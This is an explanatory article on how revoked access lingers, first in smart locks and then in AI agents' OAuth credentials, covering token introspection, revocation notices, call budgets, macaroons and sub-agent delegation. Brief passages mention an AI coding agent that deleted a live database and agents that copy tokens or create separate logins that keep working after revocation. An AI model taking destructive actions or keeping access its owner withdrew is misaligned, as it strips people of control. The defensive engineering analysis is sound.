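A keypad code that a guest had added to a Kwikset lock still worked after the owner had deleted the guest's account and unpaired the guest's phone. Kwikset kept these codes off its server so that a break-in there would not expose the codes to thousands of homes, but this also meant that owners could not see them remotely. To find the guest's code, the owner had to stand near the lock and list the codes in the app. Someone who rents out a house in another city might never do that, and would have little reason to suspect they should.

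August and Yale locks had a similar gap. To let people in during an outage, the app could add an offline key to the lock. The app was then supposed to report the key to the server, which the lock could not do itself. If the app failed to report it, the server had no record of the key, and the key kept working after the owner removed the user and synced the lock. In the test, the person who added the hidden key had owner-level access, so the danger came from someone like a former partner rather than a weekend guest.

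These locks allowed only such high-level users offline access. If August already had that rule in 2016, it would explain why, in the earlier study, a thief with the owner's phone could avoid a revocation but a former guest could not.

The Level lock had a problem with message order because its server sent separate signed changes instead of a whole list. Suppose the server grants a user permission to unlock the door, and later grants the same user permission to change the settings. If the messages arrive in the wrong order, the lock should still accept both. A rule to ignore anything older than the latest message would wrongly discard the permission to unlock. But if the server then revokes the user's access, the lock should ignore any permission issued before the revocation, no matter when it arrives.

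Messages to Level's lock had timestamps, but the lock accepted old ones because messages sent through a phone often arrive late. If an old grant reached the lock again after a revocation, it restored the user's access. The signature didn't prevent this, since the server had issued the grant.

The numbered list from 2016 would have stopped this, because each new list replaces everything before it. Zhou and colleagues object that sending the whole list burdens a low-power device, and note that none of the ten products they studied did this. They also argue that the earlier proposal assumed the lock could store the same information as the server, which was not true of those products.

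### What the makers fixed

By the time the 2022 study appeared, seven makers had acknowledged the reports and four, including August/Yale, Level and Geonfino, had fixed the flaws, so some of these results are out of date. Okidokeys seems to have responded differently. A researcher quoted in Tom's Guide's *75 Percent of Bluetooth Smart Locks Can Be Hacked* reported a different flaw to the company, which responded by turning off its website, while Amazon continued to sell its locks.

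The same kind of failure appeared again in 2024 in Sciener's locks, which relied on the TTLock app to enforce end times. Aleph Research's *TTLock virtual keys can be reused even after invalidation* (2024) explains that deleting a virtual key also took effect only in the app, while the lock kept the information that made the key work. The CERT Coordination Center notified Sciener in November 2023 but had received no statement from the company when it last revised its warning in March 2024. The center suggested turning off some of the lock's Bluetooth functions, but conceded that this might not be practical for locks that people operate by app.

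### Making every guest deliver an update

Zhou and colleagues designed a protocol in which a guest's phone has to help update the lock in order to open it. They call it Secure Access Policy Synchronization, or SAPS. Each exchange has five steps:

1. The phone gets a token from the server and presents it to the lock. Without this step, any passerby could make the lock start the exchange over and over.
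2. The lock generates a random number and encrypts it together with its current access list. It sends the result to the phone, which cannot read it or change it undetected, because only the lock and the server have the key.
3. The phone forwards the encrypted data to the server.
4. The server checks that the user still has permission, compares the lock's list with its own, and sends back the changes along with the same random number. It also gives the phone a session key, which lasts 30 seconds for a guest.
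5. The phone passes the changes to the lock. The lock applies them only if the random number matches and nobody has altered the data.

The phone can then use its session key to open the door if the user is on the lock's updated list. A former guest gets no session key, because the server refuses the request at step 4. In the 2016 design, a phone that withheld an update left the old list in force. Under SAPS, withholding the update makes the exchange fail, and the lock's existing guest entries expire within 30 seconds anyway.

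This puts a limit on the revocation delay for guests. Let *P* be the time that a guest's entry on the lock lasts, and *N* the time that the lock waits for an answer containing its random number. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the lock has a working list at time *t*, that list matched the server's at some earlier time *t′*, where

*t* − *t′* ≤ *P* + *N*

An update can be up to *N* old when the lock accepts it, and the lock can then use it for at most *P*. In their version, *P* was 30 seconds and *N* was 20 seconds, so a guest's access could outlast a revocation by at most 50 seconds. If the homeowner deletes the cleaner's key at 10:00, the key will stop working by 10:00:50, even if nobody else comes near the door.

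The protocol also deals with the separate causes the researchers had found. A session key belongs to one user and soon expires, unlike the permanent keys in six of the products. At each exchange, the lock sends the server its whole list of codes and keys, which exposes any code or key that someone has added without the server recording it. Each random number works only once, and only one exchange can run at a time, so the lock cannot accept an old grant after a newer revocation.

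The drawback is that a guest without an internet connection cannot get in. In terms of the CAP theorem, SAPS favors consistency for guests and availability for owners, whose keys can last much longer so that they can enter their own homes during an outage. The manufacturer decides how much longer. A thief with the owner's phone could also use the longer-lasting key until someone else's phone updated the lock.

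It is also slow, averaging 6.8 seconds per exchange over ten trials, compared with 3.1 seconds for the August/Yale system. The delay could matter a good deal to users. Ho and colleagues cite a trial of phone-operated office locks at Carnegie Mellon University in which delays of a few seconds led to complaints. Zhou and colleagues ran their test on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, instead of a commercial lock. They attribute much of the delay to a slow Bluetooth connection and the programming languages they used, and expect a manufacturer could make the exchange considerably faster.

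### Offline locks in current products

Locks that wait for a phone to bring them updates are still common in apartment buildings. One supplier is DOOR, which was called Latch until August 2025 (DOOR, *New name reflects renewed momentum and sharper focus on operational simplicity*, 2025). Some of its locks are online and receive a revocation within a few minutes, but most locks on individual apartments are offline. DOOR's *How do I revoke guest access?* explains that a revocation is instant in the app, but an offline lock accepts the old credential until someone performs a "Door Sync".

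To sync the lock, a resident stands within about three meters of it and taps a button in the app. The sync usually takes less than 30 seconds and gives the lock a new list of credentials. If the resident skips it, the app may show that a guest's access has ended while the guest can still open the door. Ho and colleagues found the same mismatch in the Danalock, but DOOR warns residents about it and advises them to test the guest's credential after the sync.

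An offline lock can also take updates, without any action by the resident, from the phone of anyone who has current access to the door and has the app open. DOOR states that this happens automatically on most unlocks. This is close to the fix proposed in 2016 and has the same limit. A resident who revokes a dog walker's access while on vacation may have to wait until a family member or roommate unlocks the door with the app. If everyone else in the household uses a door code or a keycard, they may open the door every day without updating the lock.

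If the guest has a daily door code instead of access through the app, the code stops working at the end of its day even if nobody syncs the lock, so the delay is at most about a day. DOOR nevertheless tells residents not to rely on this when they want to end a guest's access early. DOOR also notes that an offline lock needs a sync before its latest activity appears in the app. A resident who checks the history from another city may therefore not see a visit the guest made after the revocation.

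Zentra, another access system, syncs its offline locks in a similar way. The app fetches the lock's database from the server, including user rights and schedules, and replaces the lock's entire copy over Bluetooth, although Zhou and colleagues thought sending everything would be too cumbersome for small devices. The app also uploads the lock's record of recent activity. The user has to stay connected to the lock, with the app open, until the sync finishes.

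The lock maker iLOQ limits the delay by making a key expire if the phone holding it stays offline too long. According to iLOQ's *Key Offline Expiration Time*, the count starts when the phone loses its network connection, and the key becomes invalid once the set time has passed. An administrator can choose a default limit and override it for a particular key. The stated purpose is to prevent someone from keeping the app offline to continue using a key that the administrator has withdrawn.

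Suppose a building's caretaker has a phone key with no end date and an offline limit of four hours. The phone loses its connection at 9:30, and the administrator withdraws the key at 10:00. The caretaker can still get in until 13:30, so the revocation delay is three and a half hours. The delay can never exceed four hours, because the count starts when the phone loses contact, which must happen before the withdrawal for the phone to miss it. Nobody has to visit the lock, so this approach suits the empty holiday cottage better. But it protects the owner only if the holder cannot interfere with the count. A limit that exists only in the app would have the weakness that researchers found in TTLock's end times.

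iLOQ's key fobs have no connection of their own, so their count starts each time someone programs them. The holder can restart it by connecting the fob through an app or a programming device. That is a small chore for someone who does it once a week, but a shorter limit makes it more frequent. The caretaker with the phone has a similar problem when a job in a basement without reception takes five hours. The key will then stop working even though nobody has withdrawn it.

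## How a tool learns that an agent's permission was revoked

An offline lock misses a revocation because no message reaches it. A tool's server is normally online when an agent's request arrives, so it could query the authorization server to check whether the permission is still valid. Many servers don't, because the token's format lets them check a request locally.

Suppose the homeowner withdraws the travel agent's permission at 14:00, three hours early, and the agent sends the hotel a booking at 14:01. If the token is self-contained, like a signed JSON Web Token, it carries everything the hotel's server needs to check it. The server verifies the issuer's signature, confirms that the token is for this hotel and covers bookings, and compares the end time with its clock. Every check succeeds and the hotel accepts the booking, because the withdrawal changed a record at the authorization server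 but not the token.

API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, explains that a signature proves who issued a token and that nobody has altered it, but not that the issuer still wants it accepted. The issuer cannot take back the signature on a token already issued, so revocation works only if the tool's server gets newer information than the token contains.

Self-contained tokens save a query on every request and let the tool keep working if the authorization server is down, but they can delay revocation for as long as the token lasts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page, tokens for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, generally last an hour. Without further measures, the service may take up to an hour to respond to the deletion of a user's account, because it waits for the existing token to expire.

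### What a revocation request changes

An agent's client often holds a refresh token as well as an access token. It sends the access token to the tool and uses the refresh token only at the authorization server, to get a new access token when the old one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for withdrawing either token. The client sends the token to the authorization server, which confirms that the token belongs to that client and then invalidates it.

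Under RFC 7009, an authorization server must be able to revoke refresh tokens but only "should" be able to revoke access tokens, which in internet standards means that developers may leave the feature out if they have a good reason. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both should also invalidate the access tokens issued under the same grant. If the server can revoke only refresh tokens, the client gets a success response, but its access token keeps working until it expires.

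Under RFC 7009, a revoked token should become invalid immediately, although the RFC acknowledges that the change may take time to reach every server. It defines no message from the authorization server to the tool. For self-contained tokens, it mentions only that the two could communicate in some way that had not yet been standardized.

The revocation request also comes from the client. That works when an agent has finished a job or a user has uninstalled an app, but it is little help against an agent that an attacker controls. Danalock's revocations failed in a similar way when the guest's phone did not pass them on. The homeowner would need to withdraw the permission at the authorization server instead, which RFC 7009 allows but does not describe.

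More recent proposals have the same gap. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) describes how an authorization server should respond to a request to end all of a user's access at once. The server must revoke every refresh token and make the user sign in again before it issues new access tokens. It should also invalidate existing access tokens, but the draft says this might not be technically feasible. Another IETF draft, *Authorization revocation* (2026), says RFC 7009 is a poor fit for agents that pass permissions to other agents because it works on one token at a time.

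### Asking the issuer about each request

The most direct remedy is for the tool's server to ask the authorization server about a token before acting on it. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, set out a standard way to do this:

1. The agent's client sends a request and its access token to the tool's server.
2. The tool's server forwards the token to the authorization server, along with credentials of its own. Without that second requirement, an attacker could submit guesses until one turned out to be a valid token.
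3. The authorization server checks whether the token has started, whether it has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether this tool may accept it. If the token has a signature, the server verifies that too.
4. The authorization server replies that the token is active or inactive. A reply for an active token can include its scope and end time. A reply for an inactive token gives no reason, so that it discloses as little as possible.
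5. The tool's server carries out the action or refuses it.

If the hotel had used introspection, it would have refused the 14:01 booking. The token could then be a random string, since the authorization server keeps the details. PORTICO's handles work the same way.

The drawback is the number of queries. An agent that makes 20 calls a second would generate 72,000 queries an hour. To reduce this, a tool's server may store each reply and reuse it for a while. Reusing each reply for ten seconds cuts the queries to 360 an hour, but the agent can then make up to 200 more calls after a revocation. Richer forbids reusing a reply past the token's expiry time, if the reply includes one, and otherwise leaves the choice to the system's designers. Highly sensitive systems can turn off this storage and accept the extra traffic.

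### Having the issuer send a notice

The authorization server can also notify the tool when something changes. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains sign-in standards, approved final versions of two specifications for this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems exchange security notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about changes to a session, the period of access that follows a sign-in.

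*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) specifies a "session revoked" notice that identifies its sender, its intended recipient and what has ended. This can be a single session or every session that matches a combination, such as one user on one device. The notice may also include the time of the revocation and a reason, with separate wording for administrators and users. Another notice reports a change to the information in a token, such as a new role, so an issuer could reduce a permission without ending it. The profile covers "human or robotic users", but none of its notices is specific to an AI agent or a task.

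One sample notice lists a revocation time 168 seconds before the sender created the notice. The numbers are only illustrative, but an agent making 20 calls a second would make 3,360 calls in that gap.

Microsoft has used this approach for years. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the company released a preview of continuous access evaluation in October 2020 and made it generally available in January 2022. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Entra, its identity service, describes what happens when an administrator revokes a user's access:

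1. The user's app already has an access token from Entra for a service such as Exchange, which handles email.
2. The administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens, and Entra sends a notice to Exchange.
3. The app presents its access token, which has not expired. Exchange finds the notice and refuses the request.
4. The refusal includes a message telling the app to stop using its stored token. The app goes back to Entra, which asks the user to sign in again.

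Microsoft had to update its apps to handle the last step, because they used to reuse a token until it expired. An agent working unattended would have to stop at that step until someone signed in.

Microsoft aims for near real-time enforcement but warns that a notice may take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Removing a user from a group or editing an access policy can take up to a day to take effect, so an administrator who needs it to happen sooner should also revoke the user's sessions. The feature doesn't support guest accounts, which are probably the closest match to a cleaner's key. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

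Because notices can end access early, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions that support such notices. It says this makes apps more stable without weakening security. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good", and compares them with the normal 60 to 90 minutes. A long-lived token is safe only as long as the notices arrive. If one went missing, an agent making 20 calls a second could make about 2 million calls over the life of a 28-hour token, compared with 72,000 for a one-hour token.

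A missing notice is hard for a tool's server to detect, because receiving none may mean either that nobody has revoked anything or that the connection has failed. A server that queries the authorization server instead can detect a failure when it gets no answer. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), a draft of the minimum features that compatible products need, includes a way to test the connection. The draft's public review began in July, but the working group decided in September to make changes and start the review again, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

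### Renewing short-lived tokens

The third remedy needs no new connection between the issuer and the tool. The authorization server issues an access token that lasts only a few minutes and a refresh token that lasts longer. When the access token expires, the client presents the refresh token, and the authorization server checks whether the permission is still valid. If the homeowner has withdrawn it, the client gets no new access token, and the agent loses access to every tool as its existing tokens expire.

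The revocation delay is the time left on the current access token. With a 15-minute token, the delay ranges from zero to 15 minutes and averages seven and a half minutes if revocations come at random times. Arcade, which published an account by a contributor to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules on refresh tokens, gives 15 minutes as a possible lifetime for an MCP access token.

A shorter token lifetime reduces the delay but requires more renewals. An agent running all day would renew a 15-minute token 96 times and a 60-second token 1,440 times, and each renewal can fail. Before it adopted notices, Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

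### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules, last revised on July 28, 2026, do not specify which of these remedies to use. They do not list RFC 7009 or token introspection among the standards they build on, and they leave the workings of the authorization server out of scope. A tool's server that checks a token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient can therefore follow the rules and still accept a revoked token until it expires.

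The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) comes closest to setting a limit on the revocation delay. Authorization servers "should" issue short-lived access tokens, but the document does not specify a lifetime. A firmer rule covers public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a user's computer. When the authorization server renews a public client's access, it must replace the client's refresh token. This makes an old copy of the refresh token useless after the real client's next renewal, but does not affect an access token already in use.

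The rules also let a client request a refresh token, but the authorization server decides whether to issue one. Without it, the agent has to ask the user for access again when its access token expires, which gives developers a reason to make access tokens last longer. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the July revision's guidance on refresh tokens as a response to long-running agent tasks that involve several systems.

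Another change in the same revision may affect how developers handle revocation notices. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026) explains that a server no longer needs a shared store of session data, so an operator can run many copies and send each request to any of them. A record of revoked tokens is also shared data. If a notice reaches only one copy, the agent's next request may go to another that still accepts the token.

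The Model Context Protocol's *Enable Enterprise IdP Policy Controls* describes an additional option for companies, an extension that lets administrators control in one place which MCP servers people in the organization can use. But if a client already holds a token, stopping that token before it expires would still require one of the three remedies.

### How many calls get through

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) is the source of the earlier formula for an agent's exposure, speed times token lifetime. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, compares tokens to the copies of data that processors keep when they share a computer's memory. When one processor changes a value, the other processors' copies are out of date until they are corrected or discarded. A token is likewise a copy of a permission as it stood when the issuer granted it, so it is out of date once the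 permission is revoked.

The analysis covers four ways for an agent to lose access. It uses *v* for the agent's speed, TTL for the token's lifetime, Δ<sub>network</sub> for the time a message takes to arrive, and Δ<sub>check</sub> for the time between checks with the issuer. In the fourth case, the issuer allows the agent *n* actions, after which the agent must ask for a new credential.

| How access ends | Most operations after revocation | Values in the simulation | Unauthorized operations |
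|---|---|---|---|
| The token expires | *v* × TTL | 60-tick lifetime | 6,000 |
| The issuer sends a notice | *v* × Δ<sub>network</sub> | 5-tick delay | 500 |
| A periodic check finds the revocation | *v* × (Δ<sub>network</sub> + Δ<sub>check</sub>) | 1-tick delay, 23 ticks between checks | 2,400 |
| The action budget runs out | *n* | 50 actions | 50 |

The simulated agent updated sales records at a constant 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the issuer revoked its permission at the start. The figure for periodic checks assumes a network delay of one tick, but the rest of the scenario used a delay of five, which would make the figure 2,800.

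If an agent has a budget of *n* actions and has used *k* of them when the issuer revokes its permission, it has *n* − *k* left. It then has to ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses. A faster agent uses up its remaining actions sooner but doesn't get any more. A rate limit, by contrast, slows the agent down but leaves its credential in force, so an agent limited to one call a second could still make 900 calls with a 15-minute token.

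All ten runs of each arrangement gave exactly the result the formulas predicted. Because the agent's speed never varied, the runs confirm the arithmetic but don't show how a real service would perform. Parakhin also ran two less regular scenarios, in which the budget did not always do best. In a simulated bank with slower agents, notices allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorized operations, expiry 29.9, a 60-action budget 32.3, and periodic checks 35.3. Expiry did well partly because the 120-tick token had only 20 ticks left when permission was revoked.

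In the other scenario, a monitoring system revoked access after noticing a burst of activity. Periodic checks allowed 10.8 operations, a budget of 100 actions allowed 16.0, and notices allowed 108.0. Expiry allowed 2,950.8, but the token was set to last 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so the token could not have expired before the simulation ended. Periodic checks let fewer operations through than the budget did here, but the budget's limit holds whatever the agent's speed or the network delay.

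That limit also depends on who counts the actions. In the simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining actions and asks for renewal when it has none left. An agent that an attacker has taken over might keep acting, as guests could under TTLock's app-enforced end times. In a real system, the tool's server or a gateway in front of it would have to count the actions. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that already keep budgets outside the agent's control, including ToolFence, which checks that an agent's tool calls stay within assigned limits.

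### An agent that makes 20 calls a second

Suppose the travel agent is comparing thousands of hotel rooms at 20 calls a second when the homeowner revokes its permission. In the worst case, the issuer has just renewed the agent's credential.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | 20 × 900 seconds | 18,000 |
| 60-second token | 20 × 60 seconds | 1,200 |
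| Notice that arrives in 2 seconds | 20 × 2 seconds | 40 |
| Budget of 25 calls | Does not depend on speed | 25 |

If the notice took 15 minutes, the longest delay Microsoft warns of, the agent could make 18,000 calls, no better than with the 15-minute token. The budget does best here, but the agent uses it up every 1.25 seconds and needs 48 renewals a minute. Introspection without stored replies would need 1,200 queries a minute. Parakhin estimates that a budget of 25 adds 4% overhead and a budget of 10 adds 10%, assuming a renewal takes as long as an operation.

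A call budget works less well for a slow agent. At one call a minute, a budget of 25 calls lasts 25 minutes, whereas a 60-second token would allow about one more call. An agent that has stopped working could keep its unused calls indefinitely. Parakhin advises against time-limited credentials for agents that perform more than about ten operations a second, but combining the two limits would be safer. After a revocation, an agent could then make at most the smaller of *n* (the budget) and *v* × TTL (its call rate times the token's lifetime). With a budget of 25 and a lifetime of 60 seconds, the time limit is stricter for any agent making fewer than 25 calls a minute.

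The budget also applies separately to each credential. If the travel agent has started three sub-agents and each of the four has its own budget of 25 calls, together they can make up to 100 calls after the revocation. Even without sub-agents, the travel agent can make up to 75 calls if it has separate tokens for the calendar, the airline and the hotel, each with a budget of 25. To keep the total at 25, all of these credentials would have to share one count.

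### What a count of calls leaves out

Limiting the number of calls an agent can make does not limit the damage it can do. The travel agent can spend the homeowner's $800 in one booking, so a budget of 25 calls would not protect the money. Parakhin illustrates the danger with an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database, but an agent can do that with a single command. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most harmful actions within the budget and leaves this as an open problem. A dollar limit, like the maximum amount in Stripe's payment tokens, protects the money better because it applies however many calls the agent makes.

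The revocation delay may also be a small part of the total exposure. If the homeowner takes ten minutes to notice a problem, the travel agent can make 12,000 calls before anyone revokes its permission. Replacing a 60-second token with a budget of 25 calls would then reduce the worst case from 13,200 calls to 12,025, or about 9%. By detecting problems sooner, automatic monitoring makes the revocation delay a larger share of the total, so the choice of revocation method matters more. But monitoring can raise false alarms, and an agent that loses access by mistake may have to wait for someone to restore it.

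Checking every call slows the agent down. If the travel agent makes its 20 calls a second one after another, each takes 50 milliseconds. Adding a 50-millisecond introspection query to each call would cut its speed to 10 calls a second.

Frequent checks also make every tool depend on the authorization server, and if that server fails, the tool is in the same position as an offline lock. A client that has just received a 15-minute token could work through a ten-minute outage without interruption. With a 60-second token it would have to stop within a minute, and with a budget of 25 calls, in 1.25 seconds. Settings that reduce the number of calls after a revocation therefore also make an agent stop sooner in an outage.

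A developer can use different methods for different actions. Parakhin proposes notices for financial operations, time-limited tokens for bulk updates, periodic checks for data analysis, and budgets for agents that make rapid calls. For the travel agent, a fresh introspection query before each payment would probably be better than relying on a notice arriving in time. The agent may run thousands of searches but make only two or three bookings, so an extra 50 milliseconds on each booking would hardly matter. For searches, the hotel could reuse a stored reply. A fresh query would still not stop a payment the hotel accepted just before the revocation.

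## Copies, sub-agents and permissions passed onward

The methods described so far disable credentials that the issuer knows about. By the time the homeowner withdraws the travel agent's permission at 14:00, the agent may have copied its token to another program, made a narrower token for the hotel sub-agent, or created a new login at the airline. The homeowner may not know about any of this. Whether the sub-agent also loses access depends on how the travel agent shared its access.

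| What the sub-agent has | Example | Does revoking the travel agent's token stop the sub-agent? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the token | The travel agent sends it the calendar token | Yes, once the calendar's server refuses the original |
| A narrower credential that includes its ancestry | The travel agent adds "travel dates only" to its token and passes on the result | Yes, once the server stops accepting the ancestor |
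| A separate credential issued on the strength of the first | An authorization server exchanges the travel agent's token for a new one | Only if someone has linked the two tokens and the server checks the link |
| A new credential created at the tool | The travel agent adds a login to the airline account | No, unless the airline tracks which token created the login |
| No credential | The travel agent makes requests on the sub-agent's behalf | Yes, but revoking only the sub-agent's permission may not |

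### Exact copies

A tool's server cannot distinguish a copy of a bearer token from the original, so once it rejects the token, it rejects every copy, including copies nobody knows exist. Guests could keep using copied keys at some of the locks described earlier only because deleting a guest did not make the lock reject the key.

A shared token has the same drawback as a shared door code. To shut out only the hotel sub-agent, the homeowner has to replace the token for both programs, and the travel agent may share the new one too.

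An OAuth standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, makes a copied token useless on its own. The agent's client creates a matching pair of public and private keys and keeps the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends the token and a short message signed with the private key. The tool's server checks the signature, which a thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce.

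*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's private key in secure hardware. A service would check the hardware, the user's approval and the limits on the agent's task before issuing a short-lived token tied to the key. A sub-agent would need its own key. It could use only the services and actions permitted to its parent, and its permissions would have to expire no later than its parent's.

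This protects against theft, but not against an agent that is willing to share. If the private key is an ordinary file, the travel agent can copy it along with the token. Bucci and colleagues point out that someone who cannot share a secret can relay requests instead, so even if the key cannot leave the hardware, the travel agent can still sign requests that the sub-agent has written.

Tying tokens to keys makes revocation easier when agents follow the rules. The sub-agent cannot use the travel agent's token, so it needs its own credential, which the issuer can revoke separately.

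### Narrower credentials that include their ancestry

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict further without asking the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone who has the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code. Each signature in a macaroon serves as the key for the next:

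*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *K* is a secret key that only the tool's server has, *id* is an identifier for that key, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*th restriction. The macaroon contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the latest signature. For the homeowner's calendar, the chain might look like this:

| Who | What they add | New signature |
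|---|---|---|
| Calendar server | Identifier 7F2 | *s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, "7F2") |
| Calendar server | "before 17:00" | *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "before 17:00") |
| Travel agent | "travel dates only" | *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "travel dates only") |
| Hotel sub-agent | "before 15:00" | *s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, "before 15:00") |

The travel agent gives the sub-agent a macaroon with the signature *s*<sub>2</sub>. To remove "travel dates only", the sub-agent would need *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it cannot work out from *s*<sub>2</sub>. It can still add a restriction, as it does in the last row before passing the macaroon to its own helper. When a request arrives, the calendar server starts from *K*, recalculates every signature, compares the last one with the signature on the macaroon, and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

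Because all of a macaroon's restrictions apply at once, a holder can only narrow the access it passes on. When macaroons are used as OAuth tokens, a token expires at the earliest of its original expiry and any that holders have added (Madden, 2024). The helper's access therefore ends at 15:00. If the sub-agent had written "before 18:00", access would have ended at 17:00.

If the server keeps *K* in a database under its identifier, it can revoke the whole family simply by deleting that entry. The server can then no longer calculate *s*<sub>0</sub> or anything that follows from it, so the travel agent, the sub-agent and the helper all lose access. The server doesn't need to know how many macaroons the agents made or where they are.

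The deletion, like a revocation notice, has to reach every copy of the server. Birgisson and colleagues also describe designs that encrypt *K* inside the identifier instead of storing it in a database. With no entry to delete, the server has to keep a list of revoked macaroons or wait for them to expire.

### Revoking a link in the middle

Suppose the homeowner wants to stop the hotel sub-agent and its helper while the travel agent keeps working. Deleting *K* would stop all three. The server must be able to recognize the link between the travel agent and the sub-agent and refuse every credential that descends from it.

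A Biscuit token provides this through a series of blocks. The first block contains the rights, and each later block adds checks that restrict them. A holder can add a block but cannot remove one without invalidating the signature. Biscuit's library, documented at Docs.rs, can list a revocation identifier for every block in a token. If the travel agent adds a block for the hotel sub-agent, every token the sub-agent passes on will contain that block and its identifier. A server that blocklists the identifier can then refuse the sub-agent and the helper while still accepting the travel agent, whose own token lacks the block.

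Macaroons can support something similar because the server recalculates every signature leading to the last one and could check each against a list of revoked signatures. The cloud storage company Storj planned a version of this. Its *Access revocation* (2020) defines a "tail", a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of part of a macaroon, for this purpose. A request to revoke a macaroon had to include one of its parents, so a holder could revoke macaroons it had passed on but not the one it had received.

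Identical macaroons are a problem for this approach. If the travel agent adds "travel dates only" to the same macaroon for two sub-agents, both get the same signature, and revoking one revokes the other. To revoke them separately, the travel agent would have to add something unique to each macaroon. Biscuit avoids the problem because separately generated tokens have different revocation identifiers even if their contents are the same.

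More recent designs also revoke individual links in a chain of permissions. The specification for UCAN, another format for such chains, lets a holder revoke a particular delegation and pass on the power to revoke it. *VERA* (2026), a scheme for workflows that cross organizations, requires a revocation to name the withdrawn link rather than a whole credential or everyone below it, partly because a delegate may have another sponsor.

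Normally only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires *K*. Biscuit's main convenience is that checking a token requires only a public key, which the issuer can give to any number of verifiers. This makes revocation harder, because every verifier must receive the revoked identifier, and any that misses it will keep accepting the token.

A macaroon's issuer can instead add a restriction that requires regular proof from a separate checking service that nobody has revoked the macaroon. Every narrower macaroon derived from it inherits this restriction. If each proof lasts 30 seconds, the homeowner can disable them all within 30 seconds by having the service stop issuing proofs.

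### Separate credentials from a token exchange

OAuth has a standard procedure for exchanging one token for another. The travel agent presents its token to the authorization server and asks for one that covers only hotel searches. The server applies its rules and issues the new token, which the travel agent gives to the sub-agent. The new token can identify both the homeowner and the agent acting for them, so the hotel can tell the two apart.

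*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts token exchange with macaroons and Biscuit. Each exchange requires a request to the authorization server, which takes time, but it keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler because the server issues every new token.

When a token is exchanged for a new one, the new token doesn't automatically end when the old one does. The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, treats an exchange as a one-time event and leaves any link between the two tokens' revocation to each deployment. Suppose the travel agent exchanges its token at 13:50 for a one-hour token for its sub-agent, and the homeowner revokes the travel agent's token at 14:00. If the hotel checks only the signature and end time of the sub-agent's token, the sub-agent can keep working until 14:50. If the exchange took place at 16:45,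 the sub-agent could continue until 17:45, well past the end of the travel agent's own permission.

Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, proposes that a delegated credential must never outlive its parent. This would end the sub-agent's access by 17:00, but it wouldn't stop the sub-agent at 14:00. To do that, the hotel has to find out that the parent token is no longer valid, which it can do only if the new token identifies its parent or the authorization server records the connection.

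The Internet-Draft by Nelson (2026), *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, includes such an identifier. Each sub-agent's permission identifies its parent permission, and the verifier checks that it covers no more than the parent does. An issuer can also mark a permission as too important to accept without an online check, and a verifier that has lost its connection must then refuse it. For example, the issuer can have a payment permission refused offline, as with Lockitron, while letting a weather report permission work offline, as with Danalock.

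Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object to putting the permission in a token because its contents stay fixed after the server issues it and a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. They instead keep a graph of who has delegated to whom and consult it whenever an agent tries to act. If the homeowner removes the connection to the travel agent, the sub-agent no longer has a path back to the homeowner through that agent, so the next check fails. This method has the same drawback as introspection, since every check needs access to the current graph.

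### Credentials an agent creates at the tool

An agent with enough access can create a credential independent of its own. Suppose the travel agent's permission at the airline includes managing the account, and it adds a second login for the sub-agent so that both can work at once. The airline keeps its own record of this login, with a separate password and perhaps no end date, so revoking the travel agent's token doesn't affect it. The keypad code on the Kwikset lock was the same kind of credential, and it kept working after its creator was removed from the lock.

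A macaroon's ancestry does not help here, because the agent used the macaroon to create the login but did not derive the login from it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about tokens that have created other tokens or started long-running jobs. Revoking the original token may leave other routes open. The paper's protocol therefore keeps listing any descendant it cannot account for as open or unknown. An owner who sees "two unresolved" has a reason to investigate, whereas the Danalock owner saw only that the revocation had succeeded.

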